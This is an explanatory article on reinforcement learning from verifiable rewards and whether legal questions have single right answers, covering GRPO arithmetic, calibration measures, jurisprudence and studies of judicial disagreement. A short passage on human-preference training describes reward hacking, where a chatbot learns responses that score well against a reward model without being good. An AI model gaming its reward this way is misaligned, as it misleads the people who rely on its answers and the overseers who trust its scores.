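# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in law and other fields without settled answers

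## How reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model answers a question many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Developers first used the method at scale for mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. They now also apply it to law, where it is harder to decide what the program should check an answer against. Two competent lawyers who have read the same statute and precedents may give a client opposite advice without either having made a mistake.

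### One training step

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one partly at random. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and RLVR depends on this variation.

In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model might answer eight times, each time showing some working and then putting a final number in a marked box. A small program called the verifier extracts the number and compares it with the stored answer key, which here is 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that answers ending in 77 become more likely and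 the others less likely. Training repeats this over thousands of questions, usually returning to the same ones many times.

Written out, this binary reward is

R(y, y*) = 1 if y matches y*, and 0 otherwise,

where y is the model's final answer and y* is the key. The working earns nothing in itself. A response that reaches 77 through two errors that happen to cancel gets the same 1 as a careful sum. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, left the working ungraded on purpose, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

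Something still has to turn the ones and zeros into an update. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. For an answer with reward r it computes an "advantage",

A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that answer, and a negative one lowers it. (Most versions also limit how far one update can move the model.)

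Suppose two of the eight answers are 77. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of correct answers in a group of G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) centres its analysis on this formula. In this example, the standard deviation is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. GRPO pushes harder toward a correct answer when fewer answers in the group are correct. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about 2.65.

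Bay and Yearick prove that s also sets the size of the whole update for a question. The value of s peaks at 0.5, when half the answers are right, and falls to zero when all of them are right or all of them are wrong, since every reward then equals the mean. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they put the share of groups with all right or all wrong answers at 44% for groups of eight answers.

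A model learns only from questions on which its own answers disagree. In mathematics, such disagreement means that the model can't yet solve the problem reliably. On a question that divides experts, it may mean something else, but the formula still pushes the model toward the answer key.

### Where the method and the name came from

Updating a system according to whether its answer was correct is an old idea, and Lambert remarks that it is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Several research groups tried it on language models from 2022 onward. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO, mainly to save memory. Proximal Policy Optimization, the standard algorithm at the time, needs a second model of about the same size to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* still came from a trained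 model rather than a fixed rule.

The method got its name in November 2024 from *Tulu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024). Lambert and colleagues had first planned to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They trained models on roughly 30,000 prompts, which covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions that a program can check the model has followed. Their smaller model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of grade-school word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on a harder set.

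Two months later DeepSeek-AI combined GRPO with rule-based checking on a much larger scale. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rest of the industry soon adopted the approach. In July 2025, models trained partly in this way solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) treats as the tipping point. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of machine-checked code, working with the company's Claude, another model trained partly in this way.

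### The contrast with human preferences

Most chatbots also go through an older kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the standard method. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any response a score. The difference between two responses' scores is the predicted log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one, so a difference of 1 means a person would prefer it about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

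This suits a request such as "explain opportunity cost", where a good response is clear and helpful but no answer key could list every good one. However, the reward model only imitates human judgment, and with enough training against it, the chatbot learns to produce responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. After seeing this happen, DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks. A later stage of its training did use preference scores, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Lambert and colleagues got better results from the verified reward alone than from adding a reward model's scores to it.

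DeepSeek-AI sorted its training questions by whether a rule could check the answer, and used a reward model for the general ones. Applying RLVR to law moves legal questions from the general group to the group that rules can check. Someone working on legal AI would understandably prefer a verifier, but using one is only a good idea if legal questions have the properties that a verifier needs.

### What a verifier takes for granted

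Using a program to check answers against a key assumes that one correct answer exists, that the key contains it, and that the program can recognise a match.

In mathematics, recognising a match is mostly an engineering problem. The verifier has to accept both 1/2 and 0.5, and software for comparing symbolic expressions handles most such cases. Matching is harder in legal prose. If the answer key is "the claim fails" and the model's answer is "the claim probably fails unless the notice was late", a program can't determine whether they match by comparing strings.

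The answer key can also be wrong. Suppose the person who wrote the prime-number question counted 1 as a prime, as some mathematicians once did, and entered 78. If two of the eight answers make the same mistake, they now get the advantage of 1.73, and the six correct answers get −0.58. The GRPO formula doesn't depend on whether the key is right, so training continues normally, and the model's score against the key rises while it gets worse at primes.

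Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards can work on questions with many correct answers, as long as there is a settled fact about whether each answer is correct. Many different programs compute the Fibonacci numbers, more than an answer key could list. Developers instead write unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with known outputs (the tenth number should be 55, for example). Any program that passes gets the reward. Lambert gives this as one way in which "verifiable" rewards differ from learning from a single ground-truth answer.

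Accepting every answer to a disputed legal question that a good lawyer could defend is only partly like accepting every program that works. Working Fibonacci programs all return the same numbers, so it doesn't matter which one the user gets, but defensible legal answers may contradict each other, and a client deciding whether to sue can't act on both.

### Measuring confidence against the key

A binary reward also fails to distinguish a lucky guess from a well-grounded answer, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes. It gives "I don't know" the same zero reward as an error. Training with this reward therefore encourages the model to guess and gives it no incentive to signal when it is guessing. Researchers measure the effect by asking the model to state its confidence in each answer and comparing those numbers with how often the answers are correct.

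Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 of them match the answer key, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 match, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error condenses this into one number for a whole test. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten) and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 match the key, and 40 answers at 50%, of which 22 match. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfect score is zero, and Damani and colleagues measured 0.37 for a small model trained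 with binary rewards to answer questions from several paragraphs of text. The model got 63% right, so an error that large means it claimed near-certainty almost every time.

The Brier score applies to single answers. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a match counts as 1 and a miss as 0, and lower is better. An answer given at 80% confidence scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it matches and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Ten such answers with eight matches average 0.16. If the model had claimed either 100% or 60% confidence on all ten, the average would have been 0.20. The 80% claim scores best of the three because it equals the actual match rate. In general, the expected Brier score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of a match, a property that makes it a proper scoring rule.

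The two measures can give different results. A model that is right half the time and assigns 50% confidence to every answer has an expected calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.25, and its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An equally accurate model that assigned 100% when right and 0% when wrong would score zero on both.

All of these numbers are calculated as if the answer key were correct. On a disputed question, a well-calibrated model predicts the key's answer well, but its confidence may not reflect how strong the answer is.

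### Why a question may have no usable key

Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet. Quanta Magazine distinguishes Olympiad problems, which have known answers, from the open questions of research. The Riemann hypothesis was an open question until November 2026. The lack of a known answer doesn't have to stop training, because a proof checker can pass or fail a proof that no one has seen before.

Other questions depend on values, such as whether a city should spend its surplus on parks or on lower taxes. People who agree about every consequence of both plans can still weigh those consequences differently, so an answer key that a developer writes for the question will reflect somebody's priorities.

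The rules leave other questions open. For example, a lease says that the landlord must give reasonable notice before entering, and the landlord gave 18 hours. Everyone agrees on the facts, and perhaps on the values too, but the wording and the earlier cases may support both a yes and a no on whether 18 hours was reasonable. A court's ruling would provide an answer for the answer key, though legal philosophers disagree about whether the court would have found that answer or chosen it.

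The difference matters to a developer because more research may produce an answer key for an open problem in mathematics but won't produce one for the city's budget. For the lease, it may only clarify why both answers are defensible. Legal decisions tend to mix all three kinds of problem. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must predict what the defendant will do, weigh liberty against public safety, and apply a standard that may not specify how much risk is too much.

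A July 2026 introduction to a special feature on law and AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* ends with a few questions the field has yet to answer. The first is "How should we train models when law is contested?"

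## Whether legal questions have single right answers

In 2024, the United States Supreme Court stopped deferring to government agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. The majority in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* reasoned that every statute, however impenetrable, has a "single, best meaning." Justice Kagan replied in dissent that Congress's instructions sometimes run out before they settle the question. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, starts from this exchange and reports that a broad consensus of legal scholars sides with the dissent. Checking legal answers against an answer key that lists one correct answer per question assumes that the majority is right.

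### The defensible set

Take again the lease that requires reasonable notice, and the landlord who gave 18 hours. The defensible set, S, contains the outcomes that accepted legal reasons can justify. The idea comes from Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, who compared all the results a judge could imaginably order with the results a judge could square with the statutes, precedents and other legal materials taken as a whole. If S has one member, the law is determinate for that case. If S contains everything imaginable, the law is indeterminate. Where the law excludes some results but leaves several, Solum calls it underdeterminate. (Read literally, his definition of that last term also covers a set with one member, but he plainly means the middle case.)

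For the lease, S may contain both "the landlord broke the lease" and "the landlord kept to it", but not an order that the landlord hand over the building. Solum argues that even the hardest case rules out nearly every conceivable outcome, since one of the parties will win rather than a stranger, and no court will declare that Mickey Mouse is the president.

A case becomes hard when S includes a win for each side, not simply when S is large. The fine for a traffic offence may vary within a range, so S has many members, but the driver loses under all of them. A developer could safely write an answer key for "is the driver liable?" but not for the exact fine.

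Leiter (1995) argues in *Legal Indeterminacy* that Solum greatly overstates the importance of the difference between law that leaves several outcomes open and law that allows any outcome. Leiter is concerned with whether judges decide by law, and two defensible outcomes are enough to raise that doubt. How much the difference matters for a verifier depends on how the developer words the question. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are defensible, the verifier has nothing to reject. But if the question is "advise the tenant", most of what a model could write is indefensible, including invented statutes and remedies that no court can grant. A verifier could usefully reject those answers without knowing which of the remaining ones is best. Developers who turn legal questions into yes-or-no items to simplify verification may therefore lose much of what a verifier could have checked.

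### Whether an answer exists, and whether anyone can know it

Someone who says that a legal question has no right answer may mean that no such answer exists, that nobody can find it, or only that competent lawyers disagree about it. Capps uses three instructions to separate whether an answer exists from whether anyone can know it. "Select any number between one and twenty" has no single right answer. "Guess which number between one and twenty a random-number generator selected" has one, but nobody can work it out. "Select the number of squares that a full team of chess pieces occupies" also has one, 16, which anyone who knows the rules of chess can work out.

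The two failures are usually called metaphysical indeterminacy, where no single answer exists, and epistemological indeterminacy, where one may exist but nobody can be justified in picking it out. Leiter takes the distinction from a 1990 article by the legal philosopher Ken Kress, and counts a case as easy only if it is determinate in both ways.

Whether lawyers agree is a third, separate question. Two lawyers may disagree because one of them missed an amendment, even if the law was clear. A whole profession can also agree on a reading that the highest court later rejects. Agreement is the only one of the three that researchers can measure directly, since they can ask fifty lawyers and count their answers. Estimating the size of S from that count requires a theory of law, and the main theories give different results.

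### Hart's core and penumbra

The standard example in this debate is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) to argue that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as a family car, surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones, such as bicycles and toy cars.

Hart developed the view in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he traced the penumbra to two limits on lawmakers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that had ordinary traffic in mind never decided how much peace and quiet it would give up so that children could drive electric toy cars. The words of the rule don't decide the toy car case, so the judge has discretion and must strike a balance "between competing interests" (Hart, quoted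 in Caputo 2025, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*).

Hart didn't think most of the law was like this. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he wrote that law operates successfully over "vast areas of social life" because people can generally recognise particular acts and things as instances of a general rule. For example, people can tell that a delivery van is a vehicle without asking a court.

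The American scholar Lon Fuller challenged even the core. He imagined residents who want to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller used the truck to argue that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but nobody can tell whether this rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. On Fuller's view, the van is an easy case only because everyone can see the rule's purpose.

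Hart and Fuller would both keep the van out of the park, so an answer key that excludes it is correct under either theory. They would disagree about a verifier that matches facts to a definition of "vehicle". It would mark "the memorial may stay" as wrong, but Fuller would say that answer may well be right.

### How precedent narrows the open area

Courts keep ruling on penumbral questions, and each ruling affects the next one. The philosopher John Horty, building on a proposal by Grant Lamond, explains this effect without relying on a core of settled meaning. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) presents his account using Hart's park example.

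Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle. One reason to prohibit it (d) was that it has a motor and can reach speeds that endanger pedestrians. One reason to allow it (r) was that people ride it for recreation. By basing its decision on d despite r, the court ranked d above r. On Horty's account, the precedent's contribution to the law is this ranking, d > r.

The next case concerns a motorised scooter. Both d and r apply, and an earlier court has already ranked them, so the court must classify the scooter as a vehicle, and S has one member, "prohibited". Only r applies to a child's tricycle. There is no reason for a prohibition, so the court must not classify the tricycle as a vehicle, and S has one member, "allowed".

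An ambulance is different because its emergency function (e) is a reason that no court has weighed. Since the ranking d > r doesn't include e, the court may decide either way, and S has two members. If the court lets the ambulance in despite the danger, it adds e > d to the ranking, and a later court deciding whether to admit a fire engine on an emergency call has less freedom than this one had.

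As rulings accumulate, courts must give one particular answer to more of the questions they could once decide either way. Heydari and Leowald, who propose using formal verification of legal arguments as a training reward, conclude that more of the law can become suited to such checking over time.

It will grow only if the same reasons keep coming up, and new inventions tend to bring new ones. A delivery robot, for example, has no rider and isn't there for recreation or emergencies. Lawyers can also disagree about whether two cases present the same reason. If the scooter can reach only half the speed of the moped, its owner's lawyer will say that d is absent. The lawyers then disagree about how to describe the facts, even though the ranking is clear.

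### Dworkin's single right answer

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the idea that judges make new law when existing rules don't settle a case. In "Hard Cases" (1975), he imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman learning and patience. Hercules works out which set of principles best justifies the statutes and precedents as a whole, then determines which party those principles favour. Dworkin argued that this party had a right to win before the judge ruled, even if no ordinary lawyer could be sure of it.

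*Law's Empire* (1986) applies the method to an English case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. A mother suffered psychiatric harm after a careless driver injured her family, but she saw them at the hospital, not at the scene. Earlier courts had compensated people who were at the scene or arrived soon afterwards. Caputo cites the case as one in which several resolutions fit precedent. Dworkin accepted that more than one candidate can fit past decisions. Hercules then asks which of them shows the legal record in its best moral light, and this further test is supposed to reduce S to one member. The test can do this only if moral principles are part of the law, as Dworkin held.

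Dworkin's "No Right Answer?" (1978) attacks the assumption that a legal claim can't be true unless someone could demonstrate it once all the ordinary facts are known. If he is right, disagreement among good lawyers doesn't show that a legal question has two right answers. Fermat's Last Theorem gives some support to his view, since it was true for the three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. But mathematicians already agreed on what would count as a proof. When two judges have read the same cases and weigh the principles differently, no agreed procedure can show which of them is mistaken.

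Leiter argues that the more kinds of material a theory admits as legal reasons, such as policy and political morality, the easier it becomes to contest whether any particular outcome is correct. Dworkin's moral test may leave a single answer in S, but it makes that answer harder to identify, and a developer has to identify it before putting it in an answer key.

Capps reaches a conclusion similar to Dworkin's without treating morality as a necessary part of law. He points out that disciplinary authorities have punished judges for deciding close cases by tossing a coin, which would be odd if the law had left the choice open. Judges also nearly always write their opinions as though the law led them to the result. The philosopher Joseph Raz answered the coin-toss argument by saying that when the law runs out, a judge still has a professional duty to choose the morally best outcome. Capps replies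 that a professional duty on judges is itself a legal norm, so the law hadn't run out.

That reply may rescue the claim that an answer exists, but "whatever is morally best" gives little help to a developer who has to write the answer key. Capps calls his conclusion tentative, and he leaves out the choice of remedy or sentence, where several options might be equally good. He compares a judge in a close case to a cook cutting two tablespoons from a stick of butter by eye. There is a correct place to cut, and the cook can make an educated guess at it. Two able judges may guess differently in good faith, though at most one is right.

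### The realists and their successors

The American legal realists, who were most influential in the 1920s and 1930s, thought that legal reasons often fail to settle the cases that courts hear. *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (Leiter, 2010) defines the opposing view, formalism, as the view that legal reasons justify "one and only one outcome", either in all cases or in a significant and contested range of them.

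According to Leiter's 1995 article, the legal reasons include sources, such as statutes and past decisions, and the accepted ways of getting rules out of them. They also include the accepted ways of sorting facts into legal categories and of reasoning from rules and facts to a decision. Several outcomes can become defensible at any of these points, even if everyone agrees on which statute applies.

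Solum takes an example in contract law from the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy. Suppose a builder halfway through a job demands another $10,000 for the same work, and the owner agrees. Under one rule, the builder can't enforce the promise, because the owner got nothing new in return. Under another, the promise binds if the judge finds that the two sides implicitly cancelled the old contract and made a new one. Almost any facts that fit one rule also fit the other. The realists suspected that a skilled judge first decides whether the builder bullied the owner and then picks the rule that gives the matching result.

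The realist Felix Cohen generalized the point, writing that every decision is a choice between rules that all fit the past cases but give conflicting results in the new one. This poses some difficulty for Horty's account. The moped ruling fits a rule about motors, a rule about speed and a rule about noise, but the noise rule would treat a silent electric scooter differently from the other two. Horty can answer that the court stated which reason it relied on, which is a good answer where courts state their reasons clearly.

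In the 1980s, a movement called critical legal studies extended the claim from some cases to all of them. Its strongest version, as Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) explains, holds that a lawyer can justify any result in any dispute as legally correct. Girardeau Spann, a writer in the movement, applied this even to the constitutional rule that a president must be at least 35. If the rule's purpose is to ensure maturity, a court could allow an unusually mature 34-year-old. The position still has defenders. Pi's *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* offers two theorems meant to show that neither precedents nor statutes can limit which outcomes are legally correct.

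Solum replies that a single easy case refutes a claim about every case. For example, the first paragraph of his article doesn't slander Gore Vidal, and a homeowner who eats ice cream in her own kitchen breaks no law. Even if Spann's argument works, it would allow a 34-year-old president but not an immature 11-year-old one, so the law would still rule out many outcomes. Some critics also relied on a philosophical puzzle about whether any rule can determine how it applies. Solum grants that logic can't rule out a meaning of "motor vehicle" that excludes blue Mercedes on Tuesdays, but he notes that nobody would decide a traffic case differently because of it.

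The critics had shown that contract law grew out of conflicting values, such as individual freedom and concern for others, and some inferred that the law itself was contradictory. In a passage of "Legal Indeterminacy" (1989) that Capps quotes, Kress also objected that this inference wrongly assumes that "the forces and motivations which produce law become law". A housing statute may be a compromise between privacy and property, for example, and still set a clear notice period of 24 hours.

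Leiter agrees that the claim about all cases is wildly implausible, but he isn't impressed by the examples against it. Kress and Solum both give many examples like Solum's remark that walking a dog doesn't violate the antitrust laws. Nobody would sue over that, so it is very weak evidence that antitrust law is determinate when people do sue. Solum concedes that doctrine underdetermines the results "in many, but not all, actual cases", so he and Leiter are closer than their tone suggests. Together they make a good case that S almost never contains every outcome, and that in a fair number of litigated cases it contains more than one.

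Judges can be predictable even when the legal reasons leave the outcome open, because their habits and politics are fairly stable. A computer that predicts what courts will do therefore doesn't settle whether legal questions have single right answers. Leiter distinguishes rational determinacy, where legal reasons justify one outcome, from causal determinacy, where some set of causes produces it. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, describes a system by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy, using groups of words that occur in the court's judgments. A high score shows that the decisions follow patterns, but the other outcome may have been just as defensible.

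### What the answer key stands for

Suppose no court has ruled on vehicles in this park. On 1 June, a court holds that a motorised scooter is a prohibited vehicle, and a developer enters "prohibited" as the answer key for a training question based on the case.

If Hart is right, the key wasn't true on 31 May, because the question was open until the ruling made the law. From 1 June, "prohibited" is a correct key for questions about scooters in that jurisdiction. But a training question built from the case will usually describe the situation before the judgment, so a model that answers "the law doesn't settle this yet" is correct but gets a reward of 0. The developer could fix this by dating each question and supplying the rulings up to that date, but the correct answer for 31 May would still be that S had two members.

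For Dworkin, an answer key is true or false before the court rules, and the ruling is only evidence of which. In *McLoughlin*, the trial judge and the Court of Appeal both rejected the mother's claim, and the House of Lords then allowed it. A developer who built the key before the final appeal would have trained the model toward the opposite of the Lords' answer. The final court can also be wrong, so a key based on its ruling is still fallible. Random errors in a set of keys may roughly cancel out with enough data, but errors from a moral blind spot shared by a generation of judges won't, and a model trained on their rulings will learn it.

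On the realist view, the answer key for a case depends mainly on which judge decided it. Another judge with the same sources could have written "allowed" and justified it equally well. Training on thousands of such keys would teach a model how judges tend to rule. Its output should help a litigant estimate the chances of winning, but it would mislead someone who took it as a statement of what the law requires.

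*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) identifies a problem that arises whichever of these theories is true. The recorded outcome of a case might have been different if someone had appealed, or if the parties had gone to trial instead of settling. The paper calls this label indeterminacy and distinguishes it from legal indeterminacy. A case can easily have one without the other. For example, if a creditor with a claim that has no defence accepts half the money to avoid the cost of a trial, S has one member, but an answer key based on the settlement would be wrong.

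Capps offers the theory most favourable to a verifier, but even he claims only that a right answer exists and that a competent judge can estimate it. An answer key also requires someone to know that a given estimate is correct.

### Most legal questions are easy

A defender of the verifier can accept nearly all of this and reply that it concerns a tiny and unusual sample of legal questions. Most legal questions never reach a court, because everyone involved can see the answer. Solum describes how the sample shrinks. In the vast majority of situations that a legal rule covers, nobody considers legal action. In many others, a lawyer or a police officer explains that the law offers no remedy. Most of the remaining disputes settle, few trials lead to an appeal, and most appeals end without a published decision. A small fraction of the published decisions reach the casebooks that law students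 learn from, and editors may choose them partly because the law was unsettled.

The realists knew this as well. Karl Llewellyn, one of the leading figures in the movement, wrote that courts deal with "disputes self-selected for their toughness". The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein developed a related idea in 1984, arguing that the disputes people litigate are the ones whose outcome they can't reliably predict. (As Leiter points out, the law may be clear in some of those, and the uncertainty may come from a possibly biased jury.)

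The question of how many days someone has to file an appeal has one defensible answer. Hart, Dworkin and Leiter would all accept an answer key for it, and training a chatbot on such questions raises no more philosophical difficulty than training it on arithmetic. Estimates of how many legal questions are this easy vary, but if the share is large, a verifier can be designed on the assumption that each question has one correct answer, and that assumption will usually be correct.

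This is a convincing description of law, but training data may contain a smaller share of easy questions. A developer needs questions with recorded answers. Court decisions and casebooks are obvious sources, but the selection process has filled them with hard cases.

The training algorithm also affects which questions the model learns from. Under GRPO, a question that the model answers correctly on every attempt has no effect on the update. In a set of 1,000 legal questions, for example, 950 might be easy and 50 open. If the model later gets 98% of the easy questions right on all eight attempts, only 19 of them still affect the update. All 50 open questions still affect it if the model's answers to each are divided between ones marked right and ones marked wrong. Open questions then make up 72% of the questions the model learns from, though they are only 5% of the set.

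A developer could avoid both problems by removing open questions before training. That requires identifying which questions have only one defensible answer. In practice, the best available evidence is whether qualified lawyers give the same answer when asked separately.

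## How often experts disagree and how it is measured

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which gives researchers a rough way to measure how often judges disagree. If two judges draw cases from the same pool and one grants far more claims, they would have disagreed about some cases had they both heard them. In "How Many Cases Are Easy?" (2021), the legal scholar Joshua Fischman worked out what such disagreement can show about the share of cases with a clear answer. Earlier estimates varied widely. Many judges estimated that roughly 10% of cases are hard, while economic models of settlement imply that nearly every case in court is hard.

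### What disagreement between judges can show

Fischman's method assumes only that reasonable judges should not disagree in an easy case. If two judges would decide the same case differently, either the case is hard or at least one of them has made a clear error. The method doesn't require anyone to sort the easy cases from the hard ones, which judges would probably disagree about too.

For a pair of judges, the premise amounts to an inequality:

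d ≤ h + e₁ + e₂

Here d is the share of cases on which the two judges would disagree, h is the share of hard cases, and e₁ and e₂ are the shares that each judge gets clearly wrong. Suppose one judge grants 60% of asylum claims and a colleague grants 20% from the same pool. They would have to disagree on at least 40% of cases. If neither ever makes a clear error, at least 40% of the cases are hard. If each is clearly wrong in 10% of cases, at least 20% are hard. The grant rates are consistent with either possibility, but not with a court where 10% of cases are hard and each judge is clearly wrong in 1%, because its judges could disagree on at most 12% of cases.

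Fischman found widespread disagreement among judges in asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, so many of those cases are hard, clear errors are common, or both. Fischman also found that votes in labour and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, are consistent with 90% of cases being easy and 1% of decisions being clear errors.

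The D.C. Circuit result from Fischman's test is consistent with the judges' claim that hard cases are rare, but it doesn't prove that 90% of the cases were easy. Disagreement sets only a minimum for hard cases and errors combined, and the true figure can be much higher. For example, if every judge on a court favours tenants, they will all rule that 18 hours was too little notice, even though a good lawyer could have defended the opposite result.

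Comparing judges' overall rates can also miss disagreement. The difference in rates captures all of it only if the stricter judge is at least as strict in every case, a condition called monotonicity. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) describes research showing that a judge's strictness depends on the case. If two judges would each grant 40 of the same 100 claims, but not the same 40, their rates are identical even though they could disagree about as many as 80 claims. A judge who picks the 40 strongest claims also has the same grant rate as one who picks 40 at random.

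### Why dissent rates mislead

Three judges usually hear a federal appeal in the United States, and a judge who disagrees with the other two can write a dissent. Counting these dissents gives a simple measure of disagreement, but the dissent rate depends on which disputes settle. If settling became cheaper, fewer easy cases would reach the court and the rate would rise, even if the law were as clear as before.

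Judges also have reasons not to dissent when they disagree. A dissent takes time to write and doesn't change the result, and the judge who writes it has to keep working with the two colleagues it criticises. If one judge privately disagrees in 20% of cases but writes a dissent in only a quarter of those, the recorded dissent rate is 5%.

Even if judges dissented every time they disagreed, published decisions would leave out much of the disagreement on a court, because only three judges sit at a time. Suppose a court has ten judges, and eight would rule for the tenant and two for the landlord. About 47% of random three-judge panels would include neither of the two, and their decisions would be unanimous. Another 47% would include one of them, who could dissent. The remaining 7% would include both, and the landlord would win. A developer who copies a unanimous ruling into an answer key can't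 tell from it that two of the ten judges would have ruled for the landlord.

Comparing whole panels avoids the problem of silent dissenters. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2024) compared panels across about 440,000 federal appeals decided between 1985 and 2020, treating panel assignment as random. They classified judges by the party of the president who nominated them. In published decisions after 2000, panels of three Democratic nominees were 13.4 percentage points more likely than panels of three Republican nominees to reverse a Republican trial judge. The baseline reversal rate was 37%.

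Party differences give a minimum for disagreement, though Fischman warns that they don't directly measure the share of easy cases. At least 13.4% of those appeals would have ended differently before the other panel. Even if each panel made clear errors in 1% of cases, at least 11.4% of the appeals were hard. However, courts publish only about a quarter of their decisions, and tend to choose those that raise new or significant issues. The party effect was weaker in the unpublished, more routine decisions.

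Some of this disagreement has little to do with the law. When the trial judge was a Democratic nominee, the gap between the panels shrank by more than half. Cohen and Dehejia found this pattern in both politically charged cases and others, and suggest that party loyalty is part of the cause. The trial judge's party has no legal bearing on an appeal, so the 11.4% probably includes cases in which one panel was biased.

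### How difficult a case feels

A developer could instead ask the experts which questions are hard. This is cheaper than collecting several answers per question, but the ratings are difficult to interpret. "Judicial Perceptions of Legal Difficulty" (Sheppard, Coenen and Moshirnia, 2026, *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*) reports one study with laypeople and another with judges. In both, difficulty ratings strongly predicted how the votes divided, but the pattern differed between the winning and losing sides.

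The larger the share of judges who agreed on an answer, the easier those judges found the case. If 90 judges out of 100 would side with the tenant, those 90 tend to call the case easy, while the ten who side with the landlord tend to call it very hard. A judge who finds a case unusually difficult may therefore assume that it could go either way when nearly every colleague would reject that judge's answer.

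This matters for answer keys because developers often have only one expert per question. The study suggests that when that expert marks a question as very hard, it may still have an answer most lawyers would accept, and the expert may have chosen the other one. Developers would naturally treat such a question as open and perhaps delete it, but a second opinion would help them more than a difficulty rating.

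### Two lawyers reading the same passages

Researchers can measure disagreement directly, rather than infer it from overall rates, by having lawyers label the same text separately. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) paired passages from French civil judgments with articles of the Civil Code and asked annotators whether the court had applied the article's rule without citing it. Article 1192, for example, forbids judges from interpreting contract terms that are already clear. Both annotators answered yes for a passage noting that a judge must apply a contract's clear terms if they need no interpretation.

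Two annotators trained in French civil law labelled all 1,015 pairs, with these results:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 425 | 83 |
| First annotator: no | 256 | 251 |

They agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, or 66.6%. That sounds like a fair amount of agreement until one considers how often two people would agree by guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and c for the agreement expected by chance,

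κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

The first annotator said yes to 508 pairs (50.0%) and the second to 681 (67.1%). If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes to 0.500 × 0.671 = 33.6% of pairs and no to 0.500 × 0.329 = 16.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 50.0%, and kappa is (0.666 − 0.500)/(1 − 0.500) = 0.33, where 0.666 is the share of pairs on which the two lawyers agreed. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

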